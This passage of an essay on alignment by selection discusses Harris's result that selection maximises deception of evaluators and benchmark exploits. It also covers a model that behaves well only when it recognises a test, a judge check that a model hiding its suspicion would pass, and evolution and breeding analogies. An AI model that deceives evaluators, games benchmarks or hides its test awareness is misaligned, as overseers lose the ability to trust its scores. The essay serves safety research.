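Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge the system. The sum reaches its maximum only if both parts do, so the population ends up as capable and as deceptive as it can be. This is worse than the earlier example, where one round of selection split its gains between quality and an exploit, because here selection continues until neither part can increase further.

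Harris proposes basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He expects this to remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, but accepts that reward hacking could continue. His proof supports that caution, because if "deceiving the evaluator" is replaced with "exploiting a bug in the benchmark", it implies that the population will exploit the bug as much as possible. Objective criteria are therefore safer only if the exploits they reward do less harm than skill at deceiving people.

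Reliable tests of good behaviour are also hard to find. A program can check a sum, but language models judged many of the safety tests in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and a system might learn to mislead those judges too.

Selection might not keep people safe even if it raises fitness perfectly. Harris shows that if the benefit to people is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, its expected value converges to the average among the fittest systems. But if a single bad system can cause a catastrophe, reducing the share of such systems in the population offers little reassurance.

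### When a model suspects a test

All of these schemes assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but some recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Eicher cites *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues (2025), and argues that testing itself puts models under pressure to appear aligned.

Suppose variant A misbehaves in 40% of tempting situations unless it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 4% of tests. Variant B never recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations, both in tests and in use. Selection by test score would choose A, although A misbehaves four times as often as B in use. Selection can therefore strengthen test recognition, which raises the score, without improving behaviour.

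Developers can use held-back benchmarks to detect a model that has adapted to particular questions, but these benchmarks offer little protection against a model that recognises tests in general, because it may recognise the held-back ones too. The developer needs tests that look like ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use.

As a partial precaution in their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues also had the judge rate how much awareness the model showed of being evaluated, and they rejected any method that increased it. They kept this rule in their most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. That version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, and in about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best, a data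 set of only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

The rule can limit only awareness that a judge can see in a conversation. A variant that suspects a test but doesn't say so would pass, so selecting against visible suspicion might favour such variants. The rule also allows whatever awareness the model had at the start.

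### Natural selection and dog breeding

Even if a test were perfect and no model could recognise it, selection might produce a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with an analogy to human evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, a forum post that disputes the analogy, sets out the common form of the argument in three steps:

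1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at spreading one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry.
2. Humans did not end up pursuing genetic fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. Therefore, if developers optimise an AI for human values, they should not expect it to pursue human values.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* supports the second step with a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you now and replace you with something that would use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A being that cared only about genetic fitness would find this a wonderful offer.

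The post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the analogy, calling its first step technically incorrect and its second misleading. It argues that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection acts, while the traits that selection favours depend on the conditions at the time. Its alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, states the opposite conclusion to the analogy's. The post reasons that developers who train an AI to classify pictures select for the same thing throughout, so the AI should be more likely to keep doing it. One commenter accepts most of the points about evolution but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy for an AI that learns the wrong goal.

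Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the analogy for a different reason. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope argues that evolution slowly changed the genes that set up a brain, while the brain itself learned for a lifetime. If a brain updates twice per second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Evolution never intervened in that learning, and death erased most of what a brain had learned until culture began to pass it on.

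On this account, each person's brain today trained afresh in a modern environment, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs, and people today did not drift away from what evolution had trained them to do. Pope considers learning within one lifetime a better comparison for AI training, though still a weak one. He concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

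Other critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to dog breeding. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce and the conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the training data and the rewards. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour around people, and dogs rarely attack without provocation, apart from some breeds selected for aggression. This example is encouraging but limited, because no breeder has had to control an animal more intelligent than people, and a superintelligent dog that loved its owner might still decide to replace people with better owners.

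In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about "domestication". They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in fitness and inheritance) and will therefore produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that these conditions are minimal, and that people can select for docility, as they did with livestock. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could become a grave danger.

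Selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection for methods that change a model's weights directly. ES scores each variant's behaviour under conditions the developer sets, and the updated weights pass straight to the next round, with no lifetime of unsupervised learning in between. These methods have one advantage over breeding, which is that a pretrained language model already represents ideas such as honesty and human welfare, while a dog's genes do not. Selection can therefore favour variants that make more use of those ideas. But developers using these methods, like breeders, select on behaviour, and the comparison gives no reason to think that a high-scoring variant has the motives its developer wants.

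Pope proposes testing his view by measuring whether known advances in capability make known alignment techniques less effective. If they often did, his case would be weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in familiar conditions proves little, because humans reproduced successfully for a very long time before modern contraception. Evidence against their view would have to come from models that continue to behave well after a large gain in ability or in situations very unlike their training.

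Chen and colleagues' experiments give some support to the more optimistic side, since the trained behaviour carried over to new benchmarks and to audits. Their results on larger models are less relevant because they trained each model separately, and so did not test whether a model keeps its good behaviour as it becomes more capable. A closer test, which they did not run, would be to train a model to behave well, give it extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and then audit it again.
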